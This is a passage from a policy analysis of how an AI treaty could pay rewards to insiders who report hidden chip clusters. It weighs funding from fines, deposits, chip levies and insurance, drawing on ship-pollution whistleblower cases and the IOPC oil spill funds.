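IAPS nevertheless describes the income as fairly consistent and expects the fund to gather enough money to staff and launch the programme within one or two years. That seems optimistic, because the figures combine civil and criminal penalties, and IAPS notes that the fund might receive only the civil ones. The figures also cover every export case, while the fund could take money only from cases that depended on informants. BIS has no data on how many such cases a reward programme would produce.

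Even if every export penalty went into the fund, the penalties from the worst year would not have covered the cost of running the office. They totalled about $2.4 million, while the CFTC's office cost $3.6 million to run in fiscal 2024. Penalties from the median year would have covered that cost and left about $25 million, enough for one standard treaty reward of $20 million.

The average is a poor guide when one year is much larger than the rest. If penalties came to $29 million in each of 14 years and $1 billion in the fifteenth, the average would be about $94 million a year. A fund that planned to spend that much each year would collect too little in 14 of the 15 years. These yearly amounts are illustrative, but the observed median and maximum suggest a similar pattern.

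The reserve in the House version would help in years when fines fall short, once it was full. If informants received 10 to 30% of each fine, BIS would need $111 million to $143 million in fines from their cases to accumulate $100 million, before running costs. At the median of $29 million a year, this would take about four to five years, even if every penalty came from an informant's case.

One large case could fill the reserve much sooner. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, and IAPS mentions several reported smuggling cases worth more than $100 million each. The largest potential fine is for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It may have to pay $1 billion because front companies obtained chips from it for Huawei, a Chinese firm under American sanctions. IAPS calculates that whoever discovered the violation could have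 earned $300 million, though only if BIS collected the entire fine and awarded the maximum share. But smuggled AI chips often pass through small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia, which may have neither the money to pay a fine nor any assets in the United States.

Fines under an AI agreement would probably be at least as irregular, because few companies can afford the largest training runs and a state might go years without catching one in breach. A treaty fund could add fines to its balance after a successful case, but it could not rely on them through long periods without one.

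### When the agency benefits from the fine

An agency that keeps the fines it imposes has a reason to impose more of them. IAPS raises this worry about the chip bill, which would let BIS spend the fund on general export enforcement once it had paid all outstanding awards. The Senate's text strengthens the incentive, because any surplus that BIS had not spent by year-end would go to the Treasury.

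Under the Senate's wording, BIS would keep a fine only if the case depended on an informant, but it "may" pay an award and does not have to. It could therefore describe a case as dependent on a tip, keep the whole fine and pay the informant nothing. The House version would prevent this for fines above $1 million, because BIS would have to pay the informant at least 10%.

The best evidence on how such incentives work comes from American policing. Under civil forfeiture laws, the authorities can take property they suspect is linked to crime, often without convicting the owner, and in many states the police keep much of the proceeds. In *Finders Keepers*, Baicker and Jacobson (2007) found that counties cut their own police funding as seizures rose, and that police responded to the share they could keep after those cuts.

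Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019) found in *To Serve and Collect* that where the law made it easier for officials to keep forfeited property, larger budget deficits went with more drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people and more seizures from them. Drug arrests of white people did not follow the same pattern, a difference that a general rise in crime would not easily explain. But Kelly and Kole (2016), in *The Effects of Asset Forfeiture on Policing*, found only small effects on police work.

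The incentive should be weaker in export enforcement than in street policing. Police can choose among thousands of minor cases, and many people cannot afford a lawyer to recover a few hundred dollars. BIS handles fewer and larger cases, often against companies that can defend themselves. The finding about county budgets is more relevant to a treaty. If finance ministries saw an enforcement agency collecting large fines, they might cut its regular funding, and the agency would then need fines to keep its staff.

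IAPS proposes that the fund pay only for awards and the core work of the reward programme. These costs are modest compared with the penalties BIS already collects, so IAPS argues that BIS would gain nothing by pursuing extra ones. This argument is convincing for an ordinary year, but less so for a year like the worst since 2011, when total penalties would not have covered even an office the size of the CFTC's. The core work also includes investigating tips, which could cost a lot if BIS interpreted it broadly.

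The SEC's arrangement is safer because the agency pays its staff from its ordinary budget, however much it collects in fines. An authority enforcing an AI agreement would have particular reason to copy this, because its most urgent task might be to stop a training run or take away chips, neither of which necessarily produces a fine. If its staff depended on fines for their salaries, they might let a dangerous project continue while they built the case for a larger penalty.

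## Fining firms for treaty breaches and sharing the proceeds

A treaty body that cannot fine anyone could still receive money from fines if its member states fined firms and passed on part of the proceeds. A similar arrangement already exists for pollution from ships. MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, limits the oil and rubbish that ships may discharge at sea. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that administers it, cannot fine shipowners, so states punish violations under their own laws. The US law that implements MARPOL, the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, also rewards informants.

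The U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* lets a court pay up to half of a criminal fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. The authorities may also pay up to half of a civil penalty, which the statute caps at $25,000 per violation for each day it continues. Congress added both provisions in 1987. The reward comes out of the fine in the informant's own case, so the programme needs no separate fund.

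### What the ship cases have paid

Oily water collects in the bottom of a ship's engine room. The crew must filter it before pumping it overboard and log every discharge in an oil record book. To avoid this work, some engineers pump it out unfiltered through a removable hose or pipe, often at night and far from land. They leave the discharge out of the log, and the people who work in the engine room may be the only ones who know about it.

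In 2007 the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group agreed to pay $37 million for violations involving 12 ships, then the largest settlement for deliberate pollution from ships. A judge awarded 12 current and former crew members $437,500 each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tanker Company Sentenced for Concealing Deliberate Vessel Pollution* (2007). One was a fitter who had built a bypass pipe after officers threatened his job. He recorded its use in a secret journal. Another was an engineer whom the company was about to send home to the Philippines when a hotel night clerk helped him contact the Coast Guard.

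The 12 awards came to $5.25 million, or about 14% of the settlement. The percentage was so low because, according to the prosecutors' *Government's Amended Motion for Whistleblower Awards*, only $10.5 million of the fines fell under the ship pollution law, and the court could award no more than half of that. The rest of the settlement was fines for other crimes and $9.2 million for environmental projects. A law implementing an AI agreement should apply the informant's percentage to everything a firm pays for the same conduct. At 30% of the whole settlement, the Overseas Shipholding crew would have shared $11.1 million.

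According to the motion, none of the 12 had mentioned a reward, and the government had not told them during the investigation that they might get one. The case is therefore good evidence that a country can use fines to pay informants who expose treaty breaches, but not that money persuades people to come forward.

The United States still brings such cases. In August 2025 V.Ships Norway pleaded guilty and was fined $2 million after a crew member gave the Coast Guard photographs and video, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $2M for Maritime Pollution Offense*. The announcement mentions no award, but the law would allow the crew member to receive up to $1 million.

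Informants were responsible for 76 of 100 successful prosecutions between 1993 and 2017, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018). Those cases brought in more than $270 million, of which 206 informants received about $33 million, an average of $160,000 each. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, counted the cases. The Justice Department's own figure, cited in Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012), is lower, at over 50% of prosecutions involving the oil filter. Neither figure measures the share of all illegal dumping that informants expose, because both cover only prosecuted cases.

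An informant can't be sure how much she will receive. The U.S. Department of Justice (2016) told a Maryland judge in a letter that most awards had been the full 50%. Some, however, have been far smaller. Prosecutors asked for $750,000 for a sailor who had exposed the Japanese company Misuga. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2020) gave him half that sum, partly because he had taken part in the dumping and partly because other crew members had also helped. In *Chartworld Whistleblower Award* (2021), the informant asked for up to $450,000 and received $25,000. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)* attributes the small sum to a failure to cooperate at first.

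Tax can take a large part of what remains. In another case on that list, the tax authorities withheld $300,000 of a $1 million award. If an AI engineer needed $20 million to break even and paid tax at the same 30% rate, the reward would have to be about $28.6 million. The treaty should specify whether rewards are taxable.

### Why the United States can collect

Many of the ships in these cases fly foreign flags and dump their waste in international waters, where the United States can't prosecute the dumping. Instead it brings charges over the false oil record book that the crew presents to the Coast Guard in an American port. Without the false record, the United States would have jurisdiction only if the pollution took place in American waters, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains in *DOJ Reaffirms Expands Vessel Pollution Initiative*.

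The U.S. Code also makes the ship itself liable for the fine, and officials can refuse to let it leave until the owner posts a bond or other security. In January 2025 they held the container ship *MSC Samira III* in Philadelphia for 13 days, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case*. The ship's manager and owner later pleaded guilty and received fines totalling $1.75 million.

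To free a ship, a company may have to pay for the wages, hotels and medical care of crew members who stay behind as witnesses, and the bill grows with each day of delay. Winston & Strawn's *Two Significant Developments in US MARPOL Compliance Enforcement* warns that these costs can push a company into a plea deal it might otherwise reject. This pressure helps the government collect fines, but it is also a reason to let a judge review any similar power under an AI agreement. A company also risks losing access to American ports, a threat that David Fish, a Coast Guard captain, called "a big hammer" when speaking to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation.

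An AI agreement could copy much of this. A member state could require every firm that sells AI services or buys chips on its territory to declare all its computing clusters worldwide, and make a false declaration a crime. The state could then fine the firm for concealing a foreign cluster, even if the state had no jurisdiction over the cluster itself. Instead of holding a ship, it could suspend chip deliveries or sales until the firm posted a bond. These measures would work well against companies with customers in several member states, but a laboratory that served only its home market would have little to lose abroad.

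### Paying informants directly or through a common pool

Under an AI agreement, each member could pay informants from its own fines, as American courts do, or send a fixed share to a common pool from which the treaty body would pay them. Direct payment is simpler, and one state can start without waiting for the others. But the results can be uneven, as they have been under MARPOL. The Justice Department said in its 2016 letter that very few other countries had any record of prosecuting deliberate violations, so a sailor's chance of a reward depended on whether the ship would call at an American port.

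A common pool could pay an informant wherever she reported, which makes it more useful when one country receives the report and another collects the fine. This situation led to a dispute over the reward for Jaroslav Hornof, whose evidence was the basis for a ship pollution case in Maine. Prosecutors opposed giving him the maximum because he had not reported first to American authorities. The judge awarded him $225,000 anyway, according to the Portland Press Herald.

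The drawback is that members would have to give up money they had collected. A government could keep more of it by accepting a small fine and a promise from the firm to invest in local research, much as Overseas Shipholding paid for environmental projects. The treaty should count such promises as part of the fine. It should also set a deadline for members to pay their share, or informants could wait years for a finance ministry to release the money.

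### How large the fines must be

If R is the reward and s is the share of the fine set aside for it, the collected fine that covers the reward is

F = R/s

If a whistleblower receives 30% of the collected fine, a $20 million reward requires collecting about $67 million. A 50% share would lower that to $40 million. If the violator pays only half of the fine, authorities must impose about $133 million to fund the same reward at a 30% share.

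Ship pollution fines are far too small to fund rewards of $20 million. Taking 30% of the $270 million from the 100 cases would have produced $81 million, enough for four such rewards in about 25 years. Fines for AI breaches could be larger because the hardware is expensive. Suppose the implementing law allowed fines of up to twice the value of the hidden chips, similar to the limit on American export penalties. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 per H100, a firm that hid about 1,070 chips could be fined $67 million, and 30% of that would cover one $20 million reward.

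Fines for smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find by satellite, would be too small to fund the standard reward. A cluster of 100 chips would be worth about $3.1 million, so the maximum fine would be about $6.3 million and the informant's share about $1.9 million. That is slightly less than the $2 million that would compensate an electrician who stood to lose $1 million. Rewarding an engineer with $10 million at stake would require another source of funding.

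A common pool needs larger fines still if it also pays for cases in which nobody collects one. If u is the proportion of rewards for such cases, the average fine in the remaining cases must be

F = R/(s(1 − u))

If half of the rewards went to people who exposed governments or bankrupt firms, the average collected fine would have to be $133 million. At 80%, it would have to be $333 million. A pool can therefore cover some cases that bring in no fines, but it can't rely on fines from a few firms to fund rewards for exposing many governments.

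### Violators who would not pay

A government could refund a laboratory's fine. For example, it might collect $100 million, send $30 million to the pool and later give the laboratory a $100 million research grant. The laboratory would have lost nothing, so the fine would be unlikely to deter it. The pool would still have its $30 million, at the government's expense.

A government that wanted to avoid that cost could impose a fine of only $1 million, which would add $300,000 to the pool. The treaty would therefore need minimum fines based on the number of chips or the size of the training run. It could also prohibit refunds, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a government can call a refund a grant, a contract or a tax credit. A fine collected by another member state is harder to offset. If that state keeps the $100 million, the laboratory's own government must spend the full sum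 to reimburse the laboratory.

Exposing a secret government project produces no fine, so the pool could pay the informant only from fines collected in earlier cases against firms, if there were any.

A firm with no reachable assets is almost as difficult. If a shell company owes $100 million and pays $2 million, the informant's 30% is $600,000. The implementing law could make parent companies liable, or the hardware itself, as American law does with ships. Suppose inspectors seize 2,000 H100s, worth $62.5 million when new, and the authorities sell them at half price to a monitored data centre. The sale would bring in about $31 million, and the informant would receive $9.4 million. The half price is an assumption, and there would be no proceeds to share if the agreement required seized chips to be destroyed.

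A government might still decline to prosecute a firm that it could fine. American law lets officials refer a MARPOL case to the country where the ship is registered instead of prosecuting it themselves. An AI agreement could similarly give the firm's home state the first chance to prosecute, then let any other member do so if the home state had not acted within, say, six months. Another member could collect a fine only if the firm had assets or business there. If it had neither, the treaty body could still confirm the facts and pay the person who reported the breach from the pool, but the case would bring no money into the pool.

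### How the United Nations made Iraq pay

States have occasionally had to pay for inspections of their own weapons programmes. The main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council made Iraq accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles as a condition of the ceasefire, and sent inspectors to supervise it. In June 1991, Resolution 699 made Iraq liable for the full cost of this work.

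Collecting the money took longer. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil under UN control, with part of the proceeds going towards UN costs, but Iraq rejected the terms. In October 1992 the Council ordered states to transfer Iraqi oil money frozen in their banks to a UN account. Regular income began only after Iraq accepted the Oil-for-Food Programme and resumed exports in December 1996. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and 0.8% of the revenue went to the inspectors. Iraq sold roughly $64 billion of oil under the programme, and 0.8% of that is about $500 million.

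The UN could do this because Iraq had lost a war and no permanent member of the Security Council used its veto to protect it. Iraq also depended on one export, which an embargo had largely cut off, and had money in foreign banks. Even so, more than five years passed between the ceasefire and the first regular oil income.

The Council could use similar powers against a smaller state that broke an AI agreement, especially one with assets abroad, and could require it to cover the cost of rewards. It could not use them against the United States or China, because either could veto the resolution, as could Russia, Britain and France. The Iraqi precedent therefore offers almost no prospect of money from the states most able to run a secret AI project.

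### Informants who wait for the breach to grow

An informant paid a percentage of the fine may gain by delaying her report. Shipping companies have complained about this for years. Maritime Professional described sailors who collected photographs and videos for months while the dumping continued and reported it only when they reached the United States. Michael Chalos, a defence lawyer, told the Center for Public Integrity that shipowners' own compliance programmes "can't outbid the government".

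The dispute came to a head over the cargo ship *Aquarosa*. Salvador Lopez, a Filipino crew member, joined the ship in China in June 2010 and saw the chief engineer dumping waste. Lopez took photographs to show the American government, and passed a note to Coast Guard inspectors the day after the ship reached Baltimore in February 2011. The ship's operator objected that Lopez had told no one, even though the ship had called at 16 ports in eight months and company superintendents had visited four times.

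In its *Bench Decision Re: Whistleblower Award* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland did not accept that the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably. It awarded him $550,000 out of a possible $925,000, which it considered enough to encourage other sailors. According to Maritime Professional, a Texas court took the objection more seriously and cut a proposed award from $500,000 to $200,000. Only days before he gave the Coast Guard hundreds of photographs, that informant had signed a statement that he knew of no violations.

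The Justice Department replied that sailors had few good alternatives. Other countries seldom brought prosecutions or protected witnesses, and some company managers had discouraged internal reports or punished people for making them. Even when a company acted on an internal report, the pollution could continue. In the V.Ships case, a junior crew member reported illegal discharges to the company, which dismissed the chief engineer, but under his replacement the crew washed oily waste from a filter straight into the sea. "How else would you know?" John Cruden, a former Justice Department official, told the Center for Public Integrity in defence of paying employees for such information.

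Much of the delay in ship cases occurs because only one country reliably prosecutes and pays rewards. If Lopez could have earned the same reward by reporting in Singapore or the Netherlands, where the ship also stopped, he would have had less reason to wait until it reached Baltimore. An AI agreement could remove this cause of delay by accepting reports from anywhere.

Informants would still have an incentive to let the fine grow. Suppose an engineer entitled to 30% of the fine could receive $20 million by reporting today, and each month of waiting would add $10 million to the fine. Her reward would rise by $3 million a month. But another informant might report first and take the whole reward, so waiting one month would raise her expected reward only if the chance of that was below about 13%. In a small, closely watched project, she might well judge the risk to be lower.

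For an AI agreement, such a delay could be disastrous. Another month may be enough to finish a training run, and the finished model is much easier to copy than the chips. The treaty body could reduce the temptation to wait by basing the reward on the scale the violator had planned, which internal documents might show. The engineer would then receive as much for stopping a run in its first week as in its last. The treaty body could also reduce the reward for each month of unexplained delay, while allowing time to gather evidence and move a family to safety. It should not adopt the rule shipping companies would like, which requires people to report to their employer first, because the warning would give the firm time to move its chips.

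### Poor violators and successful deterrence

Paying rewards from fines also gives informants more reason to report rich violators than poor ones. The Justice Department acknowledges in its letter that awards in ship cases depended on the defendant's ability to pay, as well as on the number of charges and port calls. Under an AI agreement, suppose one firm had failed to declare some chips and could pay $200 million, while a nearly bankrupt company was secretly running a far more dangerous training project and could pay only $1 million. If informants received 30% of the fine, reporting the first would earn $60 million and reporting the second $300,000. Lawyers who work for a percentage of the award would also prefer the first case, as would an agency that depended on fines for its budget.

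The scheduled reward described earlier would correct this for informants by guaranteeing them a minimum based on the danger of the breach. But the pool would need another source of money for almost all of the second informant's reward.

The pool would also lose income if it deterred violations. With a 30% share, one collected fine of $67 million every two years would bring in an average of $10 million a year. If the fear of informants reduced that to one fine every ten years, the average would fall to $2 million, less than the CFTC spends each year administering its programme. The pool would still need its reserve, because people who doubted that it could pay would be less likely to report.

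Fines for ship pollution have not yet run out. Overseas Shipholding's crews ran fresh water past an oil sensor to disguise what they were pumping overboard. Almost 20 years later, prosecutors described the same trick on the *MSC Samira III* (Schuler, 2026, *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges*). Shipping has thousands of vessels and many small violations, so fines keep arriving even though each is modest, whereas a reward pool funded by AI fines would draw on far fewer firms.

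### Staged breaches

The best argument for paying rewards out of fines is the protection against staged breaches that Beri and Baker point out. If a firm's owner and an employee stage a breach and share the reward, their joint gain is

reward − fine the firm actually bears − cost of staging

If the reward is a percentage of the fine, a firm and an informant who stage a breach to collect it jointly lose money, because the fine is always larger than the reward. If the reward comes from another source, they could profit whenever the firm escapes the fine. The examples below assume a reward of $20 million and a staging cost of $1 million.

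| What happens | Fine the firm bears | Joint result |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays the fine, which funds the reward | $67 million | Loss of $48 million |
| The firm is a shell, and other money makes up the reward | $2 million | Gain of $17 million |
| The government refunds the fine | $0 | Gain of $19 million |
| Nobody imposes a fine, and outside money funds the reward | $0 | Gain of $19 million |

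In the third row, a fine pays for the reward, but the government's refund undoes the protection. If a treaty body accepted refunded fines as income, it would have to treat the reward as though it came from outside money.

Confiscating the hardware without compensation can restore part of the protection. At $31,000 a chip, a plotter who surrendered 640 new H100s would lose about $20 million. The treaty body could therefore cap the reward for exposing a firm at the fine it collected plus the value of the hardware it confiscated. If it confiscated a cluster of 16 chips and collected no fine, the cap would be about $500,000, too little to compensate most engineers. Inspectors would also have to value the chips in their actual condition, since a plotter might use old or broken ones.

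For larger rewards, the treaty body could pay in instalments and recover the money if it later discovered that the breach had been staged. Recovery alone is a weak deterrent. If staging a breach costs $1 million and brings in $20 million, the chance of discovery must exceed 95% before the plot loses money on average. If the plotters also had to pay a $20 million penalty, a 48% chance would be enough. A prison sentence might deter people who couldn't pay the penalty. The first instalment would have to be large enough to support an honest informant who had just lost her job.

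None of these financial rules stops an employee from staging a breach without her employer's knowledge. She could connect undeclared chips to the company's network, report them and collect the reward, while the company paid the fine and lost the hardware. Even funding the reward entirely from the fine wouldn't deter her, because she doesn't share the company's loss.

The treaty body would need to refuse rewards to anyone who planned or started the breach, but it should not exclude everyone who took part. The fitter on the Overseas Shipholding tanker built the illegal pipe under threat, and his journal greatly strengthened the prosecution. American courts have reduced the awards of people who participated. In the Hornof case, two crew members who had helped carry out the scheme but later assisted investigators received $12,500 each.

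The same rule would have to apply to government projects, because the director of a state laboratory could use public money to stage a small breach and have a friend report it for the reward. The state itself would have little reason to stage a breach, since a real project would usually cost far more than $20 million.

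## Taking the money in advance through deposits, levies and insurance

A reward pool funded by fines runs short when the violator is a government, a shell company or a bankrupt firm. The treaty body could avoid this by collecting money before anyone breaks the agreement and keeping it in a standing reward fund, so that it can pay informants without first collecting a fine. The money could come from deposits that members lose if they cheat, a yearly levy on firms with many AI chips, or insurers that guarantee their clients' fines.

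### Deposits that a violator loses

On joining, each state or firm would place money with a neutral holder, an arrangement called escrow. It would get the money back if it kept the rules and lose it if the treaty body found it in breach. Let D be the deposit, c the chance that the treaty body detects a breach, and G the gain from cheating. Keeping the rules pays when

cD > G

Suppose a firm would gain $30 million from a hidden cluster that the treaty body has a 25% chance of finding. To deter the firm, the deposit must exceed $120 million. If rewards persuaded more insiders to speak and raised the chance to 50%, a deposit of just over $60 million would be enough. The formula assumes the firm keeps its gain even if inspectors find the cluster. If it lost the gain as well as the deposit, the minimum deposits would fall to $90 million and $30 million.

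Economists developed this idea for environmental agreements, which also lack an authority that can fine states. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose a two-stage scheme in which every state first decides whether to pay a deposit. If all pay, each gets its money back once it has done its share of the work. If any state refuses, the holder returns all the deposits and no state has any obligation.

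*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007), an earlier version of the work, gives the minimum deposit, which a small example can illustrate. Four states can each spend $100 million on cleaner air, and every dollar spent brings each of them 40 cents of benefit. If all four spend the money, each receives $160 million of benefit. But a state that holds back saves $100 million and loses only $40 million, so it gains $60 million by cheating. A deposit of more than $60 million removes that gain, whatever the other three do.

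Each state would need at least $160 million available to cover both the work and the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing the work into steps if that is too much. With $10 million of work a year, a deposit of just over $6 million would be enough, because the holder would return it each year and the state would then deposit it again.

The main advantage is that the holder, perhaps the World Bank, only has to refuse to return forfeited money, which is much easier than making a state pay a fine. But the model assumes that the holder knows who has done their share, and Gerber and Wichardt would put the burden of proof on states. That works for spending on cleaner air, which a state can prove, but a state can't prove that it has no secret data centre. If the chance of detecting a cheat were only 25%, the minimum deposit in the example would rise from $60 million to $240 million.

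Laboratory experiments give the scheme some support. *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) found that deposits brought groups close to the best possible result when an agreement required everyone to join. Deposits worked far less well, and sometimes disrupted cooperation, when only some members had to join. This matters less for the draft by Scher and colleagues than for a climate treaty, because at first only the United States and China would sit on its Council and pay.

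A second experiment is more relevant to AI, where any realistic deposit would be smaller than the gain from cheating. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that even deposits too small to deter cheating increased cooperation, because paying them helped the group coordinate. The effect persisted when participants were unsure how much they would benefit. Still, people in a laboratory have much less at stake than governments competing over a military technology.

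*A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (Hovi, Greaker and colleagues, 2012) proposes that each state pay a deposit at ratification and add to it every year until its commitments begin. The total should be at least as large as the cost of complying. *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?* (Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre, 2013) adds that a state should lose some or all of its deposit if it withdraws. Otherwise it could keep the money by leaving just before it was found in breach.

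The threat to take a violator's deposit is arguably credible because the other members benefit from the forfeiture. In an agreement between two rivals, the same benefit would give each a reason to accuse the other falsely. Sending all forfeited money to the reward fund would reduce that temptation.

Hovi and colleagues doubt that states would adopt such a system. Some would struggle to find the money, and consensus rules allow the most reluctant country to block it. In *Effective climate agreement not likely* (Amundsen, Lie and colleagues, 2014), Hovi says that China opposes international intervention in domestic affairs on principle and would not even accept international monitoring of its emissions. An AI agreement would require China to accept far more intrusive checks.

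### A deposit too small to deter can still pay an informant

No deposit could match the value a government might put on a decisive lead in AI. If a government valued the lead at $10 trillion and had a 50% chance of escaping detection, the deposit would have to exceed $20 trillion to deter a breach, about two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year. The $10 trillion is only an illustration, but even a much lower value would require an unaffordable deposit.

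A deposit could also become too small to deter a breach. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, lists escrow among its more speculative options. It argues that if AI produced enormous economic growth, a sum that looks very large today might soon seem trivial. An aggressive government could pay the deposit, behave well until it had the lead, and then give up the money. By then it might also be powerful enough to take the deposit back.

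If the United States and China each deposited $100 million, a government racing for a decisive lead might not care about losing its deposit, but the money can still finance rewards. The size of a reward depends on what the informant stands to lose, regardless of the state's gain. Either deposit would cover five standard rewards of $20 million, an amount that an engineer on the project might well care about.

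The holder would have to release the reward once technical staff had confirmed the facts, without waiting for a Council decision. The treaty should also require the violator to refill its deposit, although a government willing to break the agreement might refuse. If it did, the other deposit would have to cover later informants.

Deposits could fund rewards even if no state forfeits them. Under Hovi's plan, states that comply get their money back with interest. If an AI agreement returned the deposits but kept the interest, $250 million in deposits earning 4% would bring in $10 million a year, the assumed average cost of rewards. States would give up only the interest, which finance ministries may find easier to accept than a permanent payment.

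States could also deposit hardware. Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. Losing computing power would directly reduce a state's chance of gaining a lead, so hardware might deter better than cash. Hardware is less suitable for paying informants, because chips lose value quickly and the other members might prefer to destroy them.

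Deposits from firms are easier to enforce, because a member state can make them a condition of buying chips. At $2,000 per chip, a firm with 10,000 chips would deposit $20 million, enough for one standard reward. With interest at 4%, tying up the money would cost the firm $800,000 a year. A shell company would have to pay before it received any hardware, so it could not avoid the deposit by going bankrupt later. But a firm that smuggled all its chips would pay nothing, so the fund would need other money to reward whoever exposed it.

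### Levies on firms with many chips

A levy is simpler than a deposit because firms don't get the money back. The best working example is the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which compensate people harmed by oil spills from tankers. Governments manage the Funds, but the companies that receive the tankers' oil pay for them. According to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents in over 45 years. By the end of March 2025, 122 states had joined the 1992 Fund Convention, the main treaty behind the Funds (IOPC Funds, 2025).

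The tanker's owner pays first. Britannia P&I's *IOPC Funds Amended Guidance for Members States on definition of Ship* (2026) explains that the owner's liability depends on the ship's size and is capped at 89.77 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR), a unit of account worth slightly more than a pound. The 1992 Fund then raises the total available to 203 million SDR, and a Supplementary Fund raises it to 750 million for its member states. An AI reward fund could likewise use the violator's fine or deposit first and the levy only for the rest.

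Under the levy described in the IOPC Funds guide to contributions (2025), each member state reports every company or public body that received more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in the previous year. The Assembly decides how much money the Fund needs and divides that sum by the total tonnage. In November 2025 the Assembly decided to raise £8 million for the General Fund from about 1.445 billion tonnes, or roughly half a penny per tonne. A receiver just above the threshold would owe about £830.

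The Fund invoices the receivers directly, and a government doesn't have to pay on their behalf unless it has volunteered to, so a finance ministry can't hold up the money in its own budget. State-owned companies and government authorities pay on the same terms as private firms, which would matter for AI because governments may own some of the largest clusters.

The system depends on governments reporting honestly and companies paying on time, which does not always happen. The record of the November 2025 meetings (IOPC Funds, 2025) includes a resolution on overdue oil reports and unpaid contributions. An AI treaty body could check reports of chip ownership against its own records of chip sales.

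The General Fund covers administration and the first 4 million SDR of each incident. For a larger spill, the Assembly opens a separate fund and sends extra invoices after the accident. The levy decided in November 2025 came to £34.5 million, including three such funds, according to *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025). After the tanker *Erika* sank in 1999, receivers paid in £118 million, and the Fund eventually returned £51.2 million it had not needed.

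Collecting money only after someone has earned a reward would work badly. Every AI firm would learn of the reward from the unexpected invoice, which could put the informant in danger. Informants might also doubt that the firms would pay. The treaty body should therefore copy the General Fund and collect enough in advance. The General Fund's levy has still varied widely, from nothing in four of the years since 1996 to £13 million in 2024, because the Assembly asks only for what it expects to need.

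### What a chip levy would cost

An AI levy could use the same calculation. To raise T dollars from N chips, the levy per chip must be T/N. There is no official count of AI chips in use, so the table below shows the levy needed to raise $10 million a year under three assumed totals, measured in H100 equivalents.

| Chips covered | Levy per chip | Bill for a firm with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
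| 2 million | $5.00 | $500,000 |
| 10 million | $1.00 | $100,000 |
| 20 million | $0.50 | $50,000 |

Even the highest of these levies is less than 0.02% of the roughly $31,000 that an H100 costs, so the uncertainty about the number of chips hardly affects whether firms could afford it. Building a $100 million reserve within five years while also paying for rewards would require a levy about three times as high, which is still no more than $15 per chip.

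The treaty body should charge by computing power rather than per chip, because firms could otherwise cut their bills by buying fewer but faster chips. It should also exempt small owners. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers clusters of more than 16 chips, but at $1 per chip, an invoice for a cluster near that size would cost more to send than it brought in. A threshold of 10,000 chips would set the smallest bill at $10,000.

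Most of the money from a chip levy would come from a few companies in one or two countries, which could cause political trouble. When the Supplementary Fund first collected contributions, for 2006, Japan had received almost 32% of the oil. A temporary rule capped its companies' share at 20%, and receivers in other countries paid the difference. China, the world's largest oil importer, has kept its mainland out of the 1992 Fund Convention and runs its own fund with a levy on domestic cargo owners. Its companies would have owed a large share of the international levy. The United States could object to a chip levy for the same reason, but the sums would be trivial for its AI companies.

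A more basic objection is that honest firms would pay for the dishonest, because a firm can avoid the levy by hiding its chips. The levy also wouldn't deter cheating, since a violator would pay the same rate on its declared chips as everyone else. But honest firms benefit when someone exposes a rival that is gaining an advantage by cheating, and the treaty body could refund part of the levy whenever it collected a large fine.

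Unlike fines, the levy still brings in money when rewards deter breaches. Once the reserve was full, the treaty body could lower the rate or stop charging for a time, as the oil fund has done.

### The fine-insured bounty

Firms would pay insurance premiums in advance, and the insurer would cover the much larger cost of a fine. The economist Robin Hanson combined insurance with rewards in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wanted to replace most of ordinary criminal law. Courts would punish nearly every crime with a fine, and everyone would need an insurer able to pay it. Private bounty hunters would gather evidence, prosecute the case and receive a bounty if they won.

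The state would still define crimes, judge cases and set the fine and the bounty for each offence. In Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson calls the system "fine-insured bounty" and suggests setting the fine at the harm a crime causes divided by the chance of catching the criminal, plus the cost of enforcement. A crime that caused $10 million of harm and had a 20% chance of detection would carry a fine of $50 million plus enforcement costs. The idea of making potential offenders show in advance that they can pay is older. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* traces it to the legal scholar Randy Barnett's argument that offenders should repay their victims.

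People who wanted to stop dangerous AI research later adapted the system. In one early hypothetical version, Arkansas would impose a $1,000 fine on anyone who advanced AI and give the money to whoever reported them. Someone who had bought many AI chips would pay more for insurance, as a driver with a record of running red lights does. The website Extinction Bounties advocates the system only for a few activities that could cause human extinction.

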